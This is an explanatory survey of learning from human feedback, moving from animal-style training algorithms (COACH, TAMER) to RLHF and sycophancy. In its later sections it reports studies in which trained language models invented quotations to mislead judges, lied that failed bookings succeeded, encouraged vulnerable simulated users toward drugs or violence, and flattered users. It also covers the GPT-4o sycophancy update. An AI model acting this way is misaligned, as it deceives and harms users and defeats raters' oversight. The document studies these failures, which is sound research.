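All three sets of scores differed significantly from zero. Workers whose dog had previously been bad gave significantly higher scores than either the "alright" or the "good" group, and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

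This is unusually clean evidence that a learner's behaviour influences human feedback. The step was identical for all three groups and the instructions fixed the goal, so the difference must come from what the workers had seen and read about their dog. A worker who praised the formerly bad dog may still have wanted the shortest route and been rewarding progress towards it, rather than lowering the standard like a grader who accepts "most" in place of "all". No one could tell which from the slider readings alone.

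The results fit the broader idea of policy-dependent feedback better than they fit the advantage. A dog that always takes the "alright" route is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of its first step is zero, but workers gave that step −18.3. The advantage should also be lowest for the formerly good dog, which had got worse, but its score wasn't the lowest. The dogs' movements were programmed in advance, so feedback had no effect on them. Workers with an "alright" dog had already watched it take the long way round twice, and may have scored it low to punish it for ignoring their feedback. The words "bad" and "good" may also have affected the scores by themselves, since nobody trained a dog without such a description.

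Another possibility is that people judge an action against a standard between the learner's usual behaviour and the behaviour they want. That would explain why they punished a dog whose behaviour was "alright" but hadn't changed.

### Two ways to learn from praise

An earlier method, TAMER, fits a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ to the trainer's past feedback and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that TAMER treats feedback as a judgement against the policy the trainer has in mind, so a given action should earn the same score however the learner has been behaving. The dog experiment contradicts that assumption.

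MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as the advantage. It adapts a family of algorithms with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. In COACH the trainer takes the place of the critic. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, $f$ for the feedback and $\alpha$ for the size of each adjustment, the update after one action is

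$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Changing $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves $\theta$ in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ compensates for rare actions having fewer chances to receive feedback.

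MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback averages out to $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$, where $v(s)$ can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action taken. To see why $v(s)$ makes no difference, average the update over the actions the learner might take:

$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,\bigl(Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)\bigr) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a) \;-\; v(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(s,a)$$

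The probabilities always add up to 1, so the last sum never changes and its gradient is zero. That leaves the direction that raises the learner's expected reward.

The condition is looser than the advantage model. Feedback equal to the advantage satisfies it, with $v(s) = V^\pi(s)$, but so does feedback equal to $Q^\pi(s,a)$ alone. Feedback measured against a mixture of the learner's usual behaviour and the trainer's ideal would satisfy it too. COACH can therefore work even if the advantage is only a rough description of the feedback people give. The condition is still demanding because the trainer has to judge $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is how well things will go after each action, given how the learner will behave later.

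### Training strategies that depend on the learner's progress

Professional animal trainers learn to vary their rewards as the animal improves, and MacGlashan and colleagues show that the advantage reproduces three of their strategies. In one, called "diminishing returns", the trainer praises a good action less as it becomes a habit. In the doorway example, the advantage of the best action falls from 9.85 to 0.15. A COACH learner keeps the habit when the praise stops, so the trainer doesn't have to announce that training is over.

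"Differential feedback" means giving more praise for a bigger improvement, which directs the learner toward the changes that matter most. "Policy shaping" means praising a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishing it once the learner can do better. This helps when the learner rarely tries the best action, since a trainer who waited for it might have nothing to praise for a long time.

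They tried these strategies on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer, one of the researchers, used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave a large reward when the robot arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons.

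### How a reward can weaken a habit

TAMER can favour a worse action if it compares scores from different stages of training. In the doorway example, a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage gives the middle action +4.85 early on and the best action +0.15 near the end. A learner that treats both scores as fixed measures of quality will rank the middle action higher. The trainer would punish the middle action only after the learner had gone back to it.

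MacGlashan and colleagues produced a version of this problem on the TurtleBot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it one more reward for staying, it moved forward.

In TAMER, a positive reward can make the learner less likely to repeat an action if the reward is smaller than predicted. Suppose TAMER predicts a score of 5 for staying and 4 for moving, and each reward moves the prediction for that action halfway towards the reward's value. A reward of 1 for staying then lowers its predicted score to $5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-5) = 3$, so moving now has the higher score. In COACH, by contrast, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

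Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, recommend giving recent feedback more weight because a trainer's scoring may shift during a session. This helps the learner discard old scores, but it doesn't help when the newest score is low only because the trainer has stopped praising a good habit.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared algorithms in a simulated grid, where a program played the trainer and could give exactly the feedback they specified.

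| Simulated feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards for reaching the goal, penalties for forbidden squares | Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values, did best |
| A score for each correct action, whatever the learner's habits | TAMER did slightly better than COACH |
| The advantage under the learner's current policy | COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER runs never improved in 100 attempts |

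Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the choice of algorithm depends on which kind people give. The simulated TAMER failures may have had a different cause from the robot's unlearning. According to the paper, the simplified TAMER in the grid added each score to a running total, which a small positive reward can't lower.

### Rewards for what the learner should do next

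All these models assume that feedback refers to something the learner has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people often use it to indicate what the learner should do next. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a virtual robot, to bake a cake. They could send positive or negative messages about the situation in general or about an object they clicked on. The instructions described all these messages as feedback.

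Fifteen of the eighteen trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. She had not yet done anything with it, so they were presumably telling her to pick it up. For eight trainers, less than half of their feedback about objects concerned the last object she had used. Sophie's algorithm credited every reward to her most recent action, so encouragement to pick up the bowl could reinforce whatever she had done just before.

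Participants also adjusted to the algorithm. Many tried object messages early on, found that they had no special effect, and stopped using them. In a follow-up, a companion paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the learner so that people could guide the robot's next action, and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning.

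### Too much praise

People also tend to give more praise than punishment. In the cake experiment, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found a similar surplus in data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Total praise exceeded total punishment for 45 of them and equalled it for the other, even though eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

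A surplus of praise can make a learner avoid its goal if it tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for every step along a direct route of 19 steps, and, less enthusiastically, an average of 0.5 points per step while the learner walks in a circle. The session ends at the goal, so the direct route earns 19 rewards and the circle never stops earning. With a discount factor of 0.99, their values are

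$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{19}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 17.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 50$$

The learner does better by circling, even though the trainer gives twice as much praise per step for the direct route. With a discount factor of 0.7, however, the direct route is better, with a value of about 3.3 compared with about 1.7 for circling.

Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits". They asked online workers to train a simulated robot to find water in a maze where the shortest route took 19 steps. They randomly assigned each worker a learner with one of five discount factors. Success fell as the learner gave more weight to future rewards. After training, feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop that would have kept a learner circling forever if it didn't discount future rewards.

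Punishing more often did not reliably solve the problem, since half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created such a loop. Changing the task worked better. In a second experiment, the robot returned to the start when it reached the water and kept counting later rewards as consequences of its earlier actions. Reaching the goal therefore no longer ended the praise, and robots with a discount factor of 0.99 did about as well as short-sighted ones.

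The far-sighted robots also seemed to learn more about the goal itself. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the water. None of the successfully trained robots with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

The discount factor affected the trainers too. In the first experiment, every trainer whose robot maximised only immediate reward gave mostly praise, whereas most of those whose robots had the two highest discount factors gave mostly punishment. This result alone doesn't show policy-dependent feedback, because a robot that walks in circles makes more mistakes, and a trainer who scored every action by a fixed rule would also punish it more. The dog experiment avoids this problem because everyone scored the same step.

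### How well the advantage describes people

The surplus of praise gives another way to test the advantage model. Averaged over the actions a learner actually takes, the advantage is always zero, because

$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s) = 0$$

If people gave the advantage as feedback, praise and punishment would roughly balance over a session, but they didn't for 45 of Knox and Stone's 46 trainers. A trainer whose impression of the learner is slightly out of date would give some extra praise to a learner that is improving, because each action would look better than what the trainer remembers. An outdated impression can't explain the praise for Tetris agents that hardly improved. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to motivate the robot, and several participants said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback.

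A constant surplus in the trainer's rewards is less of a problem for COACH than for a learner that tries to maximize total reward, because the surplus becomes part of $v(s)$ and cancels on average. But a trainer gives only a limited number of rewards, so the surplus may not cancel within one short session. If every action earns praise, the learner reinforces whatever it happens to try early on.

The advantage model predicts that trainers will give less feedback as the learner masters the task, but the evidence is mixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) saw this decline when they trained agents in Minecraft with a version of COACH that uses neural networks. But the trainers were two of the researchers, who knew what kind of feedback the algorithm was designed for. In the cake experiment, people who knew less about the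 algorithm gave increasing amounts of feedback per action over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues think they gave more once they saw that it was working. MacGlashan and colleagues also point out that trainers may give less feedback simply because they are tired.

A trainer's silence is also ambiguous. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues cite research in which some trainers mainly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mainly punished mistakes. Silence is therefore a weak sign of a mistake with the first kind of trainer and of a correct action with the second, but COACH learns nothing from it in either case.

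If people don't all give feedback in the same way, a learner needs to cope with several kinds. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, studied three: the immediate reward for an action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matched what the trainer wanted, and the advantage. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under the first two because it ignores the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight the trainer gives to later rewards. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 straight away. Left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is better only when $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but COACH goes left even when $\gamma$ is much lower.

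Shah and colleagues proposed a variant, E-COACH, that discounts later feedback, and proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. For immediate rewards and the advantage, they proved convergence only to a local optimum or a saddle point, where progress can stall. For 1-or-0 feedback, the proof assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for that feedback. The proof also assumes that the trainer keeps to one kind of feedback throughout, so it doesn't cover a trainer who begins by rewarding progress and ends by marking actions right or wrong.

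### When trainers misjudge the learner

A trainer can't see a learner's policy and has to infer it from a sample of the learner's actions. MacGlashan and colleagues did not settle how much trainers' impressions differ from the actual policy, but their convergence condition helps show which mistakes would matter.

Suppose the robot at the doorway now does the best thing 98% of the time, but its trainer judges it as if it still nearly always did the worst. The trainer gives the worst, middle and best actions about 0, +5 and +10, when their true advantages are about −10, −5 and 0. Every score is too high by about 10, so the error cancels on average and the robot still learns to prefer the best action. Progress may be less steady, because the trainer praises the middle action whenever the robot tries it.

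A mistake about what the robot will do *next* is more serious. If a robot turns towards a staircase but always stops at the top, a trainer who expects it to fall will punish the harmless turn. This error affects the score for only that action, so it doesn't cancel out, and the robot learns to avoid a good route. Trainers are probably more likely to make such mistakes when they can't tell what the learner perceives. The TurtleBot's trainer, for example, could see the ball and the cylinder but not the features that the program extracted from the camera image.

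### What carries over to ratings of language models

Most RLHF resembles TAMER more than COACH, because its reward model, like TAMER's $\hat{H}$, is fitted to past judgements. Arumugam and colleagues describe Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method for learning from human preferences as inspired by TAMER. Both methods assume that people's judgements follow a fixed scoring rule.

Comparing two outputs protects this assumption to some extent. Suppose a rater judges each answer against $c$, the quality they have come to expect from the model. In the usual formula for the probability that the rater prefers output $a$ to output $b$, the expectation cancels:

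$$\sigma\bigl((r(x,a) - c) - (r(x,b) - c)\bigr) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\bigr)$$

Suppose two answers deserve 7 and 5 out of 10. A rater used to answers worth 4 might give both a thumbs-up, while a rater used to answers worth 9 might give both a thumbs-down. Both raters should still prefer the first answer by the same margin. A developer who pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of an old model and a new one would be making the same mistake as in TAMER, where scores from different stages are treated as if they meant the same thing.

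The cancellation fails if expectations affect one answer more than the other. A rater who has seen a model omit its sources for weeks might have a stronger preference for an answer with sources than they would have had at the start, just as a trainer praises a formerly bad dog for avoiding the green squares. The dog experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show that raters do it. Its workers watched one learner and knew its history, whereas a rater may see answers from several models without knowing which model wrote each one.

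Language models can also benefit from diminishing returns that don't come from raters. When training compares each answer with its group's average, as in OnlineRubrics, that average rises as the model improves, so an answer that was once rewarded may later be penalised. This comparison is close to the advantage, but a program calculates it, so no person has to judge how good the model has become.

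Positive circuits are less of a risk when a rater scores a complete answer once, because the model can't collect the same reward again by continuing to write. If developers instead reward each step of a long task, a model could again get more reward by prolonging the task than by finishing it.

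## What happens when models are trained on human approval

In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people who saw GPT-4's suggested labels moved towards them, but nobody was training GPT-4 to have this anchoring effect. In RLHF, developers train a model to produce outputs that people approve of. If outputs that sway the judge earn approval, training makes them more common. This influence can grow from one round of training to the next, and training favours whichever forms of it work best.

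### The approval argument

Training reinforces whatever earns approval, and a model can earn approval by giving a better answer or by changing the person who judges it. Unless something checks the approval, training is therefore likely to push the model partly toward changing the judge.

"Changing the judge" can mean convincing a rater that a false claim is true, or altering what the rater wants. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy, may require neither, because if raters already like agreement, a model can win their approval by agreeing. Much of the evidence for the argument concerns weaknesses that judges already had.

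The claim that training raises whatever earns approval needs a qualification, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make exact. They study an idealised form of RLHF that finds the best possible trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the original model. The result is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

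Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ is how strongly training favors high scores, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees with it 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point more than corrections. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model agrees 40% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$ it agrees 65% of the time. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, training with $\beta = 2$ would raise that to 7%. If it never agreed, training would change nothing, because training on approval only amplifies what a model already does at least occasionally.

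Training can make a model agree with users more often even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose corrections always score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise, perhaps because a few are charming. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.5. If the original model agrees half the time, gentle training ($\beta = 0.2$) lowers agreement slightly, to 49%, but harder training ($\beta = 1$) raises it to 85%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few top-scoring answers. A developer who tried only the gentle setting would not see this increase.

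Shapira and colleagues trace the extra reward for agreement to the raters. If people comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that endorses the user's view, the reward model learns that preference. In their experiments this extra reward was common, and agreement drifted in every configuration they tried.

Whether a model can earn approval by changing the rater also depends on timing. In ordinary RLHF, a rater compares two answers. If an answer changes the rater only after the rating, it gains nothing from that change unless the same person rates again and the training credits the earlier answer for the later score. So the usual method rewards misleading a rater during the comparison much more directly than it rewards reshaping their values over months.

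Even if both claims are true, the conclusion gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. If training finds good answers more easily than persuasive bad ones, most of the pressure will go into good answers. Experiments are needed to measure how the pressure divides between the two.

### Judges with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with human judges. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

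The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, a program automatically earned the reward if it passed the puzzle's two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their judges tended to write a few simple tests.

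| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the difference. Less effort by the judges can't explain it either, because the programming judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

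The judges' comments help explain the errors. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards it stuck to its answer and supported it with invented quotations or statistics that people found convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

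To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a better one. This time they rewarded the reading model only for correct answers and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the original reward. In the reading task, though, the new reward did not depend on the model's arguments, so training did not encourage persuasive ones. Judges found many of the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. The control shows that a correct reward largely avoids the problem, but a developer who also wants good explanations would still need a way to score them.

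### A challenge to the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned whether normal RLHF would have produced these models. They reviewed the code and found bugs that they consider serious enough to account for much of the result. One weakness is visible in the original paper, whose table of training data doesn't list the passage among the inputs to the reading task's reward models. Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish an invented quotation from a real one, so it can only score how good an argument sounds.

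Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. When they used a newer model and made some small fixes, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though the model still learned little of use. When they also fixed the main bugs, RLHF greatly improved the model's correctness, the reverse of the original finding. They didn't re-run the other two versions. In the programming task, they found that about 35% of the prompts were cut short before reaching the model, and that its programs were limited to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). This limit alone may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read.

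The original judges did approve more wrong answers after training, whatever bugs the training code had. But the re-run casts doubt on the claim that a standard pipeline leads to this result. The misleading models seem more likely to have come from a reward that didn't take the evidence into account. Chandna and colleagues say they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had co-written a paper arguing that it does. The forum version of the critique includes a response from the original authors.

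### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed product gave clearer evidence that approval can reward the wrong behaviour. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

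Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether people liked a model that OpenAI had trained partly on what people liked. A model that pleased users in ways that were bad for them would pass. The expert testers' unease was more useful because it didn't depend on user approval.

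The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

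OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem. The episode also doesn't show that GPT-4o changed what its users wanted, since many people already like agreement.

### Training on users who can be swayed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied training on thumbs-up feedback in simulation. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process.

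They tried four kinds of conversation and found harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds.

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat is tempted by drugs or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the failure | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
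| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These cases differ in how much the model changes the user who rates it. The political answers exploit the user's existing liking for agreement, and the booking lies give the user a false belief. The advice on harmful activities comes closest to the full argument, because the model changes what the user does and the results raise the user's later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

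Few real users may reward such behaviour, so the researchers varied how many did. In the therapy chats, the model learned to encourage harm even when only 2% of users would approve of it. It used background details about each user to tell the groups apart, and behaved well with the other 98%. In the main version, those details implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints. The problem would barely show in an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too, even when every user had rewarded harmful answers.

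Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target in this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. It can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Training on feedback from a product's own users removes that protection, particularly if the model remembers them.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy chats but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, and in the booking task it stopped the trained model from lying about reservations. But the trained model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

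The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, so the experiment shows how training on such users affects a model but doesn't measure how common they are. The training method also matters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, point out that selecting the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations from a large batch lets even a rare harmful answer into the training data if it scores well. They adapted three of the four situations to a method that compares five answers to the same prompt, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers.

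Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmfully a model treated the vulnerable users than the others. In the therapy chats, this gap shrank with model size, with a rank correlation of −0.84 (−1 would be a perfect reverse ordering). In the other two situations it grew with model size, with correlations of 0.81 for advice on harmful activities and 0.72 for politics. They attribute the reversal to features of the situations, such as whether the model has the role of a therapist and whether it has to infer what the user wants to hear.

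In the therapy chats, the larger models also earned high ratings with answers that were much less harmful. The simulated users cared about tone and personal attention as well as encouragement to give in to temptation, so a model could please them without harmful advice. This fits Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which training can amplify only what the model already produces. If a model seldom encourages drug use, training has little of that behavior to reinforce, and if warm, sensible answers also score well, training may converge on those.

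### Answers that change people and please them

The full argument applies to real people only if they prefer the answers that change them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 participants. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One of their sources was a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. On posts where the community had decided that the writer was wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

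In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues set the chatbot either to affirm users about as often as commercial models do or to disagree with them.

| Measure in the live chats | Affirming chatbot compared with the other |
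|---|---|
| How far participants felt in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | 13% higher |

People also trusted the affirming chatbot more. Participants who wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel apologised or admitted fault less often after an affirming reply (50% compared with 75%). In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, some people read that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who read that it came from an AI rated the source lower, but the reply affected their view of the quarrel just as much.

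A developer who trained on these quality ratings would therefore reward answers that made people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. That is close to what the approval argument predicts, but it is uncertain how the high ratings are linked to the change in people's attitudes. People may have rated the answers highly because they had come to believe them, or because they enjoyed the support. The answers would have earned approval by changing the rater's mind only in the first case. A study could help to separate these explanations by having people rate the answer before they decide who was right, or by including participants who were already certain.

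The comparison also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may have arisen because the disagreeing version made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. They measured intentions after a single session with American participants, and none of their models was trained on the participants' ratings. The experiments therefore provide evidence for the incentive, but evidence for the training effect has to come from work like Williams and colleagues'.

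### Whose preferences should count

Calling such influence harmful assumes a standard for judging it. If someone ends a conversation with new preferences and is happy with the result, their approval is sincere, even if they would have objected beforehand. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the judgment depends on whether it uses the person's earlier or later preferences.

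The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning gives a system one fixed reward function, $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and ending up in $s_{t+1}$. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state as well. In the notation used earlier for co-adaptation, that state is $h_t$, and it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each action can change it:

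$$P(s_{t+1}, h_{t+1} \mid s_t, h_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reward} = R_{h}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The subscript $h$ has no time attached, because somebody has to decide which state of the person supplies the score.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, three rounds of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and every further round adds another 100, so the highest-scoring policy over any period longer than two rounds is to convert him.

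The other main example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek whose great ambition is to be a poet. He does nothing to become one, and he would hate it if he did. Together, the two examples raise problems for each obvious choice of judge.

| Whose evaluation counts | What the system maximises | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | $\sum_t R_{h_t}$ | It converts Bob, because the convert's pleasure outweighs his first reaction |
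| The earlier person | $\sum_t R_{h_0}$ | It makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is; if Bob starts out as a believer, it keeps him one |
| The later person | $\sum_t R_{h_H}$ | Any influence that wins people over counts as a success |
| The person as they would have been without the system | $\sum_t \sum_h P(h_t = h \mid \text{no system})\, R_h$ | It gives no credit for changes that only the system could bring about, such as those from good teaching, and it still makes Derek a poet |

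In the table, $h_0$ is the person's state at the start and $h_H$ is their state at the end. Derek is a counterexample to the last option because he would keep wanting to be a poet if left alone, and a system that serves this wish pushes him into a life he hates.

No formula that uses only these numbers can always distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose the system introduces Bob to a demanding kind of music, which he dislikes until he has learned to hear it. The numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, yet many people would call this influence good. They would be judging by facts the numbers don't measure, such as whether Bob ended up with a better or worse understanding.

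Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate the results at least as highly as having no system. This rule forbids converting Bob, but it also forbids the music, and in many settings it would leave the system unable to act. They conclude that designers have to choose between being very cautious and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

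Their analysis bears on OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This helps with influence that people come to regret. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks now but makes users trust the website less, so only a system that counts later clicks will avoid it. But a longer view also gives a system more time to change people and to benefit from having changed them, as Bob's third round shows. Long-term satisfaction is therefore a worse target than short-term feedback when the influence prevents dissatisfaction from appearing.

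Relying on earlier preferences also assumes that people had some. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often make up a preference when asked, using whatever cues the question provides. Across two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency wasn't just noise. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether an output was harmful. On such questions, people may have no settled earlier judgement for a model to distort, which makes it harder to say how they would have answered without its influence.

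### Better-informed judges and checkable answers

Many tasks don't raise these problems, because the user wants a correct answer. A program, for example, either works or doesn't, whatever anyone believes about it. If the judge can see the evidence, or if the reward depends on a reliable test, a model gets little reward for an answer that is persuasive but wrong. Chandna and colleagues' re-run is good evidence for this, since the same kind of training that had seemed to teach a model to mislead made it more accurate once the bugs were fixed. Wen and colleagues' own control also supports it.

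Shapira and colleagues explain why reward errors are easier to fix on checkable tasks. If a proof checker rewards a false proof, a developer can fix the fault in the checker. But a reward model that scores agreement highly may accurately reflect what raters preferred, and in that case fitting the ratings more closely won't help. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above the original model's level. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers scored one point more than corrections, a one-point penalty would keep agreement at the original 20% but not reduce it. Applying the penalty also requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false.

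A checkable reward can still be too weak, like the two easiest tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Its advantage over human approval depends on how much of the goal it covers, and a narrow check may be no better than a hurried rater's judgment.

Better information has a similar limit. A user who could see the failed booking in Williams and colleagues' experiment would no longer reward a lie about it. But the model that stopped lying learned to steer people away from booking by raising doubts, and a doubt about the weather, for example, may be true. To catch this, a judge would need to compare many conversations and notice that the doubts tended to appear when the tool had failed.

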